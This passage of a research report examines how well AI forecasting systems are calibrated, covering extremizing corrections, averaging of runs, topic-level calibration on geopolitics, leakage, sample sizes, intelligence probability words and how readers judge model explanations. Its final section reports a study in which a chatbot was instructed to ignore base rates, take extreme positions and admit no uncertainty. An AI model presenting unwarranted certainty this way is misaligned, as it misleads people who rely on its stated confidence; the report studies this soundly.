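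| Overconfident | 95% and 5% | 99.4% and 0.6% | 0.183 | 0.198 |

The overconfident forecaster gave the rarer events a 5% chance, but they happen 10% of the time. The correction lowers its forecast to 0.6%, so the events happen about 16 times as often as it predicts. If they were coups, a foreign ministry that had kept a contingency plan for a 5% risk might drop it for a 0.6% risk.

### The same correction, with the opposite result

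A year later, a paper from the same Bridgewater lab and MIT tested the √3 correction again, and this time it made the forecasts worse. The main subject of *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), by Yuan, Alur and colleagues, is a method for making related forecasts agree with each other, and the correction was one of the alternatives they compared with it. Both tests used ForecastBench questions, but they differed in several other ways:

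| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast corrected | average of ten runs | single run |
| Model | o3 with search | GPT-5.1 with search |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Brier score before correction | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after correction | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

This result shows that GPT-5.1 hedged too little, if at all, to benefit from a correction this strong. It doesn't prove that the model was overconfident, since the correction would also hurt a calibrated or slightly hedging model. The result is more striking because the prompt included a warning that the model's score would penalize overconfidence. If that warning had any effect, it should have made the model more cautious and the correction more useful.

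Yuan, Alur and colleagues also tried making the forecasts less spread out. Pulling each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions lowered the Brier score slightly, to 0.1503, and shrinking every forecast toward zero lowered it to 0.1498. Neither adjustment tests overconfidence directly, because neither pulls forecasts toward 50%. The gain from shrinking toward zero suggests the model's probabilities of "yes" were a little too high, a bias that also appeared in Prophet Arena.

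Averaging ten runs helped much more, lowering the score to 0.1417. Averaging is also the most plausible reason the two tests of the correction disagree.

### How averaging changes confidence

Averaging forecasts affects confidence in two ways. First, it removes random variation between runs. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and each run of a model gives it either 50% or 90% at random. Events that a run rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time, so single runs are overconfident when they give high probabilities. The average of many runs is close to 70%, which is calibrated.

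GPT-5.1's answers varied a lot between runs. When Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked it for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not, the two answers typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. When they averaged ten runs for each probability, the typical error was about 11 points.

An average can also be underconfident even when every forecast in it is calibrated. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows why with an example in which someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of the drawn coin come up heads and correctly give a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. If both saw the same flip, 2/3 is also the right combined forecast. If they saw separate flips, the right combined forecast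 is 4/5, because a fair coin comes up heads twice in a row only a quarter of the time. The average is 2/3 in both cases, so it is too cautious when the flips are separate.

The right amount of extremizing (moving an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%) depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, so the forecasts alone aren't enough to work it out. The average of ten runs of one model needs little extremizing if the runs read the same few articles, since they also share their training. It needs more if each run finds different evidence, as the AIA Forecaster's separate searches allow.

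The superforecasters' results support this explanation. Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the superforecasters' median forecasts and found that the best coefficient was 1.72, almost exactly √3. A median, like an average, doesn't add up separate pieces of evidence. The superforecasters weren't trained with RLHF, so combining forecasts could account for much of the AIA Forecaster's hedging even if o3 itself didn't hedge. It can't account for all of it, since o3 lowered its forecast on the swimming record within a single run.

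Averaging may also explain why, in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the bots won less often than the professionals but often by larger margins. On yes-or-no questions, the bot team's forecast was the median of ten bots' forecasts, and many bots already combine several runs. This could have made the team's forecast more cautious than the bots' evidence justified. Combining a few bots still helped. Metaculus calculated that the top bot alone would have scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, either because their weaker members made more mistakes or because disagreements among the bots pulled the median toward the middle.

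### Recalibrating and capping tournament bots

Metaculus also recalibrated bots' forecasts from two earlier tournaments, held in the first half of 2025. Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant. Recalibration can't improve the Brier score by more than its calibration term, so the 0.016 gain implies a typical gap of at least 12 or 13 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency, about the same as for the Canadian analysts.

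This shows that the bots were miscalibrated but not in which direction they erred, because fitted Platt scaling can move forecasts either way. A coefficient above 1 would mean that the bots had been hedging, and one below 1 that they had been overconfident. In an early comparison, Metaculus noted that the professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. This is some indirect evidence of hedging, but the bots were also much less accurate than the professionals at the time, and a forecaster who knows less should stay closer to 50% and may still be overconfident there.

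Many of the best bots also cap their forecasts at a fixed maximum and minimum, which makes sense under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring. Suppose a cap lowers a forecast from 99.9% to 97%. The bot scores about 3 points less if the event happens and about 340 points more if it doesn't, so the cap raises the bot's average score if more than about 0.9% of its 99.9% forecasts are wrong. Such errors are easy to make, and bot makers report that bots have mistaken open questions for resolved ones and given near-certain answers.

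Capping and extremizing are compatible because they mostly act on different forecasts. In Alur and colleagues' test, most of the benefit of extremizing came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Forecasts already near 0% or 100% had little room to improve. A system can be too cautious on ordinary questions and overconfident on the few where its forecasts are nearly certain. A developer can correct both errors by extremizing first and then capping.

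Survey evidence that capping forecasts helps is weak. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, 38% of prize winners capped their forecasts, and those who did tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). In the spring 2026 survey, *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, capping barely correlated with scores across 41 bots (−0.03). The autumn result may have been due to chance, or newer bots may make fewer of the errors that caps protect against.

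Bots that extremized tended to score lower in the spring survey, with a correlation of −0.30. That could easily be chance, given that Metaculus tested 33 features. If it is real, some developers may be extremizing forecasts that weren't too cautious to begin with. Developers of weaker bots may also be more likely to try extremizing.

### Which conditions go with each error?

The clearest case of overconfidence in a forecasting system is the AIA Forecaster running without search. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran it on open prediction markets without showing it the market prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it.

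Without search, the system scored 0.3609, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It must often have been confident about outcomes that didn't happen, because a forecaster who moves from 50% in the right direction but not far enough should still beat 0.25. The system's final step, the √3 correction, would have made this worse. If a model gives 40% to events that happen 60% of the time, the correction lowers the forecast to 33%, further from the true rate.

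Lack of search doesn't always have such a large effect. On the ForecastBench questions from July 2024, o3 scored 0.1230 without search and before any correction. Those questions came soon after its training data ended, but by August 2025 that data was more than a year out of date. A model that doesn't account for how much has changed can make very confident forecasts from outdated information. However, Li and colleagues suspected that Claude models forecasting without search were hedging rather than overconfident, so the error may also depend on the model.

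Question difficulty probably matters too, since people and models both tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Alur and colleagues measured the benefit of extremizing on ForecastBench, which they call relatively easy. The 2026 questions may have been harder, because even the average of ten GPT-5.1 runs scored 0.1417 on them, compared with 0.1140 for o3 on the earlier set.

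Underconfidence is therefore most likely when a system averages several runs, each run finds its own evidence, and the questions are fairly easy. Overconfidence is most likely in a single run without search, on hard questions about recent events. A single run with search falls in between, and in the 2026 test its forecasts were not underconfident enough to benefit from extremizing. Of the three factors, the number of runs has the strongest evidence, because its effect has a mathematical explanation and also appears in human forecasts. But the two tests of extremizing also differed in model and questions. Extremizing both a single run and a ten-run average of the same model, on the same questions, would show how much of the difference comes from averaging.

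Developers therefore have to re-estimate a correction whenever they change the model, the search tool or the number of runs, and they must first wait for enough of the new version's questions to resolve.

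## Does calibration measured on mixed questions hold for wars, elections and diplomacy?

Most published calibration figures pool politics with sport, business and entertainment, so a system can have a good pooled figure and still be poorly calibrated on one of these topics. Because a system can be overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others, a correction fitted to one set of topics may fail on another.

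Suppose a system gives an 80% chance to each of 100 economic events and 100 geopolitical events, and 90 of the economic events and 70 of the geopolitical ones happen. Overall, 80% of the events happen, so the ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.16, the same as a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on events with an 80% chance. Yet the system is ten percentage points underconfident about economics (Brier score 0.10) and ten points overconfident about geopolitics (Brier score 0.22). A foreign ministry relying on the geopolitical forecasts would expect 20 of those 100 events not to happen, when in fact 30 would not.

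Poor calibration on geopolitical questions can also go unnoticed when a benchmark contains few of them. Only 2% of the questions in KalshiBench are about world affairs. A model that was 20 points overconfident on those and perfectly calibrated on everything else would have an overall ECE of 0.004.

### Results by topic

Nel published KalshiBench accuracy and Brier scores by topic for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, but not its calibration error by topic. The table compares the model's Brier scores with the score for always stating the topic's base rate. Nel's topic table leaves out politics and companies, but their combined average can be calculated from the overall score.

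| Topic | Questions | Claude's Brier score | Always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 47 | 0.187 | 0.231 |
| Sports | 83 | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Elections | 24 | 0.172 | 0.165 |
| World | 6 | 0.262 | 0.250 |
| Politics and companies | 85 | about 0.265 | 0.246 |

Claude beat the base rate on entertainment and sports, but not on elections, world affairs, or politics and companies combined. This is only a weak reason to doubt that its overall results carry over to politics. Claude got three of the six "World" questions right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 12% to 88%. The gaps in the other political categories are also small enough to be due to chance.

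A larger comparison points the other way. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models news summaries and 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024. Of these questions, 112 covered politics and governance, and 82 covered economics and finance. Eleven of the 12 models had better (lower) Brier scores on politics than on economics. The most accurate model, o3, scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics. On a second set of 130 questions from later that year, the gap was wider, at 0.087 and 0.155.

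But politics is a broad category. Lu's examples are when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate, and whether either candidate's net favourability would be above −8 on a given date. Frequent polls and a fixed calendar make such questions easier to forecast than whether a government will order an attack. The two DeepSeek models also left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered, which Lu attributes to censorship in the company's service. Their political scores therefore exclude some of the most geopolitical questions in the set.

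Lu's calibration plots show that the models were typically overconfident about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1, for example, was close to perfectly calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but its accuracy dropped sharply above that. The plots pool all topics, so they can't show whether the political forecasts were overconfident in the same way.

Lu also compared the models with Metaculus's professional forecasters, who answered 157 of the questions, 65 of them political. The professionals' score on politics was much better than o3's (0.017 against 0.120), but theirs appears to be a median across questions, while o3's is a mean. A median is barely affected by occasional large errors, which matter most for judging overconfidence. Across all topics, the professionals' mean was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's 0.135, though o3 answered more than twice as many questions. Lu gives no topic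 means for the professionals.

The main 2026 comparisons don't divide questions by topic. Metaculus included geopolitics and elections in its spring tournament, but reported results by the form of the answer (yes-or-no, numeric or multiple-choice). ForecastBench separates market questions from dataset questions. According to Epoch AI, the dataset questions draw on ACLED, a database of armed conflict, as well as economic statistics and share prices. A model could therefore get a good dataset score mostly by forecasting the economy.

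### Threats to US democracy

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares human and AI forecasts on 39 questions, all about threats to US democracy, such as whether the justice department will prosecute a leading opposition figure. Bright Line Watch, an academic project that monitors US democracy, runs the questions on Metaculus and asks each one separately for 2025–26 and 2027–28. In the summer of 2026, it compared the Metaculus users' combined forecasts with those of the AI systems Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

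Metaculus users' forecasts and the median AI forecast had a correlation of 0.88 for 2027–28 but only 0.30 for 2025–26, although those events were sooner. Many of the largest disagreements were over whether something that had already happened met the question's criteria. For example, Metaculus users gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Preseen gave 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because they had found that a recently retired vice admiral was running for Congress. Metaculus then resolved the question as "yes".

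The AI systems' readings did not always prevail. One question asked whether any state would lose its existing law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. Preseen gave 98%, FutureSearch 61% and Metaculus users 3%. Bright Line Watch did not consider the systems' evidence sufficient to resolve the question. If the question resolves as "no", Preseen's 98% will count as extreme overconfidence about politics, even though the mistake was about the wording of a rule.

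Removing disputed questions changes what a tournament measures. Metaculus annulled a question about mergers after the AI systems provided evidence that its criteria misdescribed how two government agencies work. In the spring tournament, it annulled 30 of 327 questions. If questions about the messiest political events are the most likely to be annulled, published scores will be based on tidier events than the ones analysts deal with.

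The forecasters also disagreed about which past cases were relevant. To estimate the chance that the government will prosecute an opponent, a forecaster can use the rate since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s or the much higher rate in 2025–26. Neither choice is clearly right, because the longer record may reflect a political system that has since changed and the shorter one covers a single administration. There are few comparable cases, whereas a weather forecaster can compare tomorrow with thousands of similar days.

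The three systems can't all be calibrated on 2027–28. Across 38 questions, FutureSearch's average probability was 42%, Mantic's was 34% and Preseen's was 31%, which imply about 16, 13 and 12 events. Nobody can yet tell which is closest, or whether all three are too high. The political scientists Bright Line Watch surveys have tended to be too pessimistic, so the group now lowers their forecasts to match their record.

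The 2025–26 forecasts are not yet a calibration test either. Eleven of the events had happened by the time of the report, but questions about events that haven't happened normally stay open until 31 December 2026. Almost all the questions resolved by August were therefore "yes", and scoring only those would have made even a calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too low. The forecasts also have different dates, according to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, when the events had eight fewer weeks to happen.

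### The first days of a war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models on the war that began in late February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The models' training data ended before then. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly. The moments included the first strikes, an oil tanker attack, Qatar's halt to gas production and the appointment of Iran's new supreme leader.

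For each moment, they wrote three to five checkable questions, 42 in all. They gave five models the news published up to that point, drawn from a collection that grew from 158 articles to 1,787. Each model analysed the situation and then stated a probability, which two researchers extracted by hand because the models expressed it differently. An event counted if it had happened by the time of writing (the paper is dated 18 March), which gave each event at least a week to occur.

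The models often reasoned well about material constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote that insurers could in effect close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships. The average score was 0.79 on questions about energy and trade, and 0.67 both on political signalling and on whether the war would spread to other countries or cross new thresholds. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable at tracing economic consequences than at reading ambiguous political intentions. But the comparison rests on nine questions about energy and trade, seven about political signalling and 13 about the war's spread.

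Diplomatic news misled some of the models. On 27 February, the day before the United States began striking Iran, Omani mediators reported "significant progress" in talks between the two countries. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance of direct US strikes and, in a separate question, a 60% chance that the United States would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. Gemini 3.1 Flash gave 75% and 65%. These answers are hard to reconcile, although the two questions are not exact opposites.

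Li and colleagues call such signals "diplomatic smokescreens", though they do not show that the talks were a deliberate deception. Deception would be a particular problem for calibration because a government planning a surprise attack has reason to produce the signs that usually precede a settlement. A model could learn correctly from past cases that war does not usually follow talks like these, and still be badly overconfident when a government exploits that pattern.

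Before the strikes, all five models also predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution, and in the first days GPT-5.4 predicted that the fighting would ease within one to four weeks. By 6 March, the models were predicting an informal pause after four to eight weeks, with any lasting settlement months or years away. None of them predicted a world war. The researchers did not score these answers, and the war was still going on, but less than three weeks old, when they finished the paper. Most of the early time ranges had not yet run out, so the study shows that the forecasts changed but not that the early ones were wrong.

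### What the score of 0.72 measures

The average across all models and questions was 0.72, which Li and colleagues call a measure of "calibration consistency". They calculate it as

Score = 1 − (1/N) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − oᵢ|

where pᵢ and oᵢ are the stated probability and the outcome, as in the Brier score. A score of 0.72 means that the models gave an average probability of 72% to what actually happened.

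This is not a test of calibration, because the formula does not square the gap as the Brier score does, and so it rewards overconfidence. Suppose events of some kind happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who says 80% expects a score of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

while one who claims certainty expects 0.80. A calibrated forecaster who always says 83% or 17% would average 0.72, and so would one who always claims certainty and is wrong 28% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident answers can inflate the score, and they treat the numbers as secondary to their analysis of the models' reasoning.

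The paper also gives a score for each model on each question, which allows a rough check of calibration. The score is the probability the model put on the correct side, so a score of 0.15 means that it put 85% on the wrong side. The table averages these over the five models, counting a forecast of exactly 50% as half right.

| Theme | Questions | Score in the paper | Average confidence | Correct side of 50% |
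|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | 77% | 88% |
| Spread and new thresholds | 13 | 0.67 | 80% | 71% |
| Energy and trade | 9 | 0.79 | 83% | 91% |
| Political signalling | 7 | 0.67 | 77% | 80% |
| All questions | 42 | 0.72 | 79% | 82% |

Over all 42 questions, the models look almost calibrated, or slightly underconfident. But they were overconfident by nine points on the spread of the war, and underconfident by eight points on economics and eleven on the outbreak. The hypothetical example of 200 events has the same pattern, though here a single question accounts for most of the overconfidence. The models gave an average probability of about 82% that Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to develop nuclear weapons, and it had not done so by the cutoff. Without that question, the nine-point gap falls to three.

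The themes therefore contain too few questions to show that models are overconfident about escalation. The study gives better evidence that models share their mistakes, since all five favored the wrong answer on the nuclear question. An analyst who checked whether several models agreed would not have discovered the error.

### Leakage

Leakage is also a problem for studies of past events, because the outcomes may be in the model's training data. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to ignore information about an event does not make it respond as it would without that information, so they chose a recent war and used only news dated before each moment.

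Even this may not have kept later news out of the forecasts. The paper's appendix prints Claude's answer about whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes on 28 February. The answer refers to Mojtaba Khamenei becoming supreme leader, which the paper dates to 3 March, and to Iranian missile strikes on US bases in five countries. It then gives a 95% chance that Iran will retaliate. The most likely explanation is that a news outlet updated an article without changing its original date. If so, Claude had partial information about the outcome, and its near-certainty shows little about its judgment. The other models' answers in the appendix do not mention these events, so the leak may have affected only some forecasts.

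Lu guarded more strongly against leakage in the second set of 130 questions by collecting the news on the day each question opened, so the models could not see later edits. The results were close to those on the main set, whose articles Lu collected afterwards: o3, for example, had a Brier score of 0.138 on the second set and 0.135 on the main one. This suggests that leakage through the news did little to improve the main results, although the two sets contain different questions.

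Leakage through training data is harder to rule out. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date. They accept that this cannot prove the model had seen nothing relevant, since some training documents may be more recent than the developer's stated cutoff. Live forecasts avoid both kinds of leakage, but researchers then have to wait for the outcomes, which can take years for questions about wars and elections.

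### Linked questions and sample size

Political questions often depend on the same events. If Iran and the United States had agreed a truce on 2 March, the answers to questions about oil tankers, evacuations and ground troops would all have changed. A forecaster who misjudged the chance of a truce would have been wrong on all of them, so the record would show many errors from one misjudgment.

Researchers handle linked questions in different ways. Nel allowed at most two questions from any recurring series, and Metaculus gave some linked questions less weight in its rankings of bots. Tiwari and colleagues sorted their 4,974 questions into 4,119 groups that shared an event or series. Those questions covered many subjects and came from markets, forecasting crowds and databases. Questions about a single crisis would be much more closely linked.

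A standard formula from survey research gives a rough idea of the loss. If N questions come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. The 42 questions about the war form a single group. If the correlation were only 0.1, they would be worth about eight independent questions. Having five models answer them does not help much, because the models were judging the same events and tended to make the same mistakes.

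The number needed is far larger. Suppose a forecaster gives a set of events a 90% chance, and they really happen 80% of the time. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this overconfidence, with only a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster of being miscalibrated. The required number of independent forecasts is about

(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 85

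The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, with 1.96 corresponding to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Over 85 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster should be right about 76 times and the overconfident one about 68 times, though luck typically moves each total by three or four.

Smaller errors take more forecasts to detect. Showing that events rated at 90% happen 85% of the time would take about 315 forecasts. For rare events such as coups, showing that a stated 5% should have been 10% would take about 185, even though coups would be happening twice as often as predicted. Correlation between questions raises all these figures. If the questions came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.3, the 85 forecasts needed would rise to about 160.

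These forecasts must also all be near the probability being tested. KalshiBench has 85 questions in its politics, elections and world categories combined, which would be just enough if the questions were independent and a model had given 90% to every one. But Claude gave 90% or more to only 20 of the benchmark's 300 questions across all topics.

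## How do people read and rely on a model's stated confidence?

A calibrated probability is useful only if the reader understands it as the forecaster meant it. Intelligence services have struggled with this since the 1950s, mostly because analysts expressed probabilities in words. Chatbots also use words such as "likely", often with several paragraphs of explanation. Experiments show that the length of an explanation can affect readers as much as its content.

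### From "serious possibility" to ICD 203

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers to consider an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked the CIA's Sherman Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65%, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate, and their odds ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed to the phrase.

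Kent proposed giving a few expressions fixed meanings. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted because they liked phrases such as "may well", which hint at odds without committing the writer to any. Kent admitted that they had one good argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other terms.

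The United States now has an official scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The table shows the scale's seven bands beside Kent's five.

| ICD 203 | Range | Kent's nearest term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
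| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | – | – |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | – | – |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

An event with a 90% chance is "almost certain" on Kent's scale but only "very likely" under ICD 203, so a reader needs to know which scale the writer used. The official bands are also wide. If one analyst's "likely" events happen 57% of the time and another's happen 79% of the time, both have used the word correctly, but a reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% will overestimate the first analyst's events by 18 percentage points. The official scale stops at 99%, so it has no term for complete certainty. Forecasters in IARPA's tournament did claim certainty,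 and they were wrong 16% of the time when they did.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

ICD 203 also separates the judged likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. This confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analyst understands the topic.

Confidence in a forecast describes how easily new evidence could change the estimate, not how likely the event is. Suppose two analysts each give a 30% chance that a border clash will become a war. One knows of 10 comparable clashes, 3 of which became wars. The other knows of 200, of which 60 did. The first analyst should have less confidence in the estimate. If one more clash becomes a war, the first analyst's figure rises to 36% (4 out of 11), while the second's barely changes (61 out of 201).

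Calibration tests assess only the stated likelihood. If 30% is the right figure, two analysts who both give it expect the same Brier score, 0.21, even if one has much more evidence than the other. An official deciding whether to wait for more intelligence would still want to know how much evidence each forecast is based on.

Probability and confidence are not fully independent. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that confidence in this judgment is moderate. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade (a probability above 95%) and that confidence is low, because evidence too weak to support much confidence can't justify so high a probability.

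ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. A hurried reader could take "We have high confidence that a coup is unlikely" to mean that a coup is very unlikely, when the analyst meant a 35% chance, backed by strong evidence. The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies disagreed about the criteria, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate".

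A chatbot's "confidence" is even less well defined, because it could be a likelihood, a judgment about the evidence or a mixture of the two. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by asking for probabilities and confidence separately. Seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. For each match, a model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, then rated its overall confidence in the forecast from 0 to 1.

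Averaged across the models, the probabilities were roughly calibrated, with no consistent bias. The researchers then ranked the forecasts by the separate confidence rating. In the lowest-confidence group, the result the model gave the highest probability happened 49.8% of the time, and the average Brier score was 0.620. In the highest-confidence group, the figures were 73.1% and 0.423. (Giving each of the three results a one-third chance scores 0.667 on this version of the Brier score.) The rating therefore helped identify the better forecasts, although it was not a calibrated probability.

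The rating may also be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. One-sided matches are easier to predict, so a model should be more confident about them. A calibrated forecaster who gave the three results 73%, 17% and 10% would expect a score of about 0.43, and one who gave them 50%, 27% and 23% would expect about 0.62. The two groups' scores were almost the same as these, so the models' confidence may have reflected only how one-sided each match was. In ICD 203's terms, the rating would then be a second measure of likelihood. Researchers could test whether it adds information by comparing matches with the same probabilities but different confidence ratings.

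### How models use probability words

On average, language models rank probability words in the same order as people do, but they generally assign them higher probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions, and compared the answers with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The models' average answers agreed with people's on only three of the expressions, "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

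The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The human average combines some people who take the word to mean a chance near zero with others who take it to mean a chance near 50%. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds analysts could not estimate at all. If a model summarising an intelligence report turned "a coup is possible" into a 51% chance, it would be adding a forecast that the analyst had deliberately not made.

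These tests used words on their own, and context may further distort their interpretation. The paper cites work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models translate the same word into a higher probability when it describes a statement the model rates as true than one it rates as false. People do this too, but much less. A model that rated a coup as improbable might therefore understate the probability when relaying an analyst's judgment that one is "likely".

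In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the opposite task, turning numbers into words. They gave nine models sets of 100 simulated probabilities, as if from another forecasting program. The sets centred on either a high or a low probability and varied in how tightly they clustered. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty.

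Models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but they sometimes chose a stronger phrase for a smaller number. "Miscalibrated" here refers to this error, not to a failure of forecasts to match events. The models did considerably worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. Giving them the exact figures, rather than having them work these out from the simulated probabilities, did not solve the problem. The subject of the forecast, such as floods, cancer or restaurants, also affected how well they did.

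The uncertainty task was harsh. For probabilities near 50%, the typical spread was about 7 percentage points in the least certain sets and under 2 in the most certain. A model could defensibly have called them all "highly certain", but the scoring penalised models that used only a few of the phrases. Six of the nine models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Still, the models handled analytic confidence worst, which is a reason for caution about asking a model to describe it in words.

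### What readers take from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well readers can judge a model's reliability from its prose. In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

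The researchers compared readers' estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the readers never saw. They measured discrimination as the chance that a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The table's last column covers explanations that matched the token probabilities in wording and began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

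| Model and measure | Token probabilities | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, discrimination | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated them fairly well. On the exam questions, readers clearly overestimated how often the models were right. Readers who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

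Some of the readers' apparent overconfidence comes from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked about 20 points overconfident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the token probabilities separated the two on the same questions.

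Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Discrimination was 54% with the long versions and 57% with the shortest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People also seem to favour longer explanations when they judge geopolitical forecasts. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the written reasons that forecasters gave in IARPA's tournament, where other people had rated the quality of some of them. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), but at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Length had almost no relation to accuracy. Humans wrote these explanations, but a chatbot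 can easily produce a long one for any forecast, so length is an even worse guide to the effort behind a chatbot's explanation.

Matching the wording to the token probabilities helped (last column of the table), but this result came partly from a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues showed people explanations with all three levels of certainty, then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between levels that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the ECE for people reading GPT-3.5's explanations was 0.203, which is better than with ordinary explanations but worse than the 0.150 in the table.

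Better judgments about the model did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They lacked the knowledge to improve on an answer even when they had reason to doubt it. A foreign ministry's specialists would know more than these participants, though perhaps not about every country they might ask a model about.

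### An overconfident assistant that helped

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that advice from an overconfident model improved people's forecasts on average, which is surprising if readers are this easily swayed. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the exchange rate between the dollar and the Russian rouble. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots.

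Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo. One was instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters, and the other to ignore base rates, take extreme positions, admit no uncertainty and present all this as reasonable. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast. People with the superforecasting assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the overconfident assistant had 28% less. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant.

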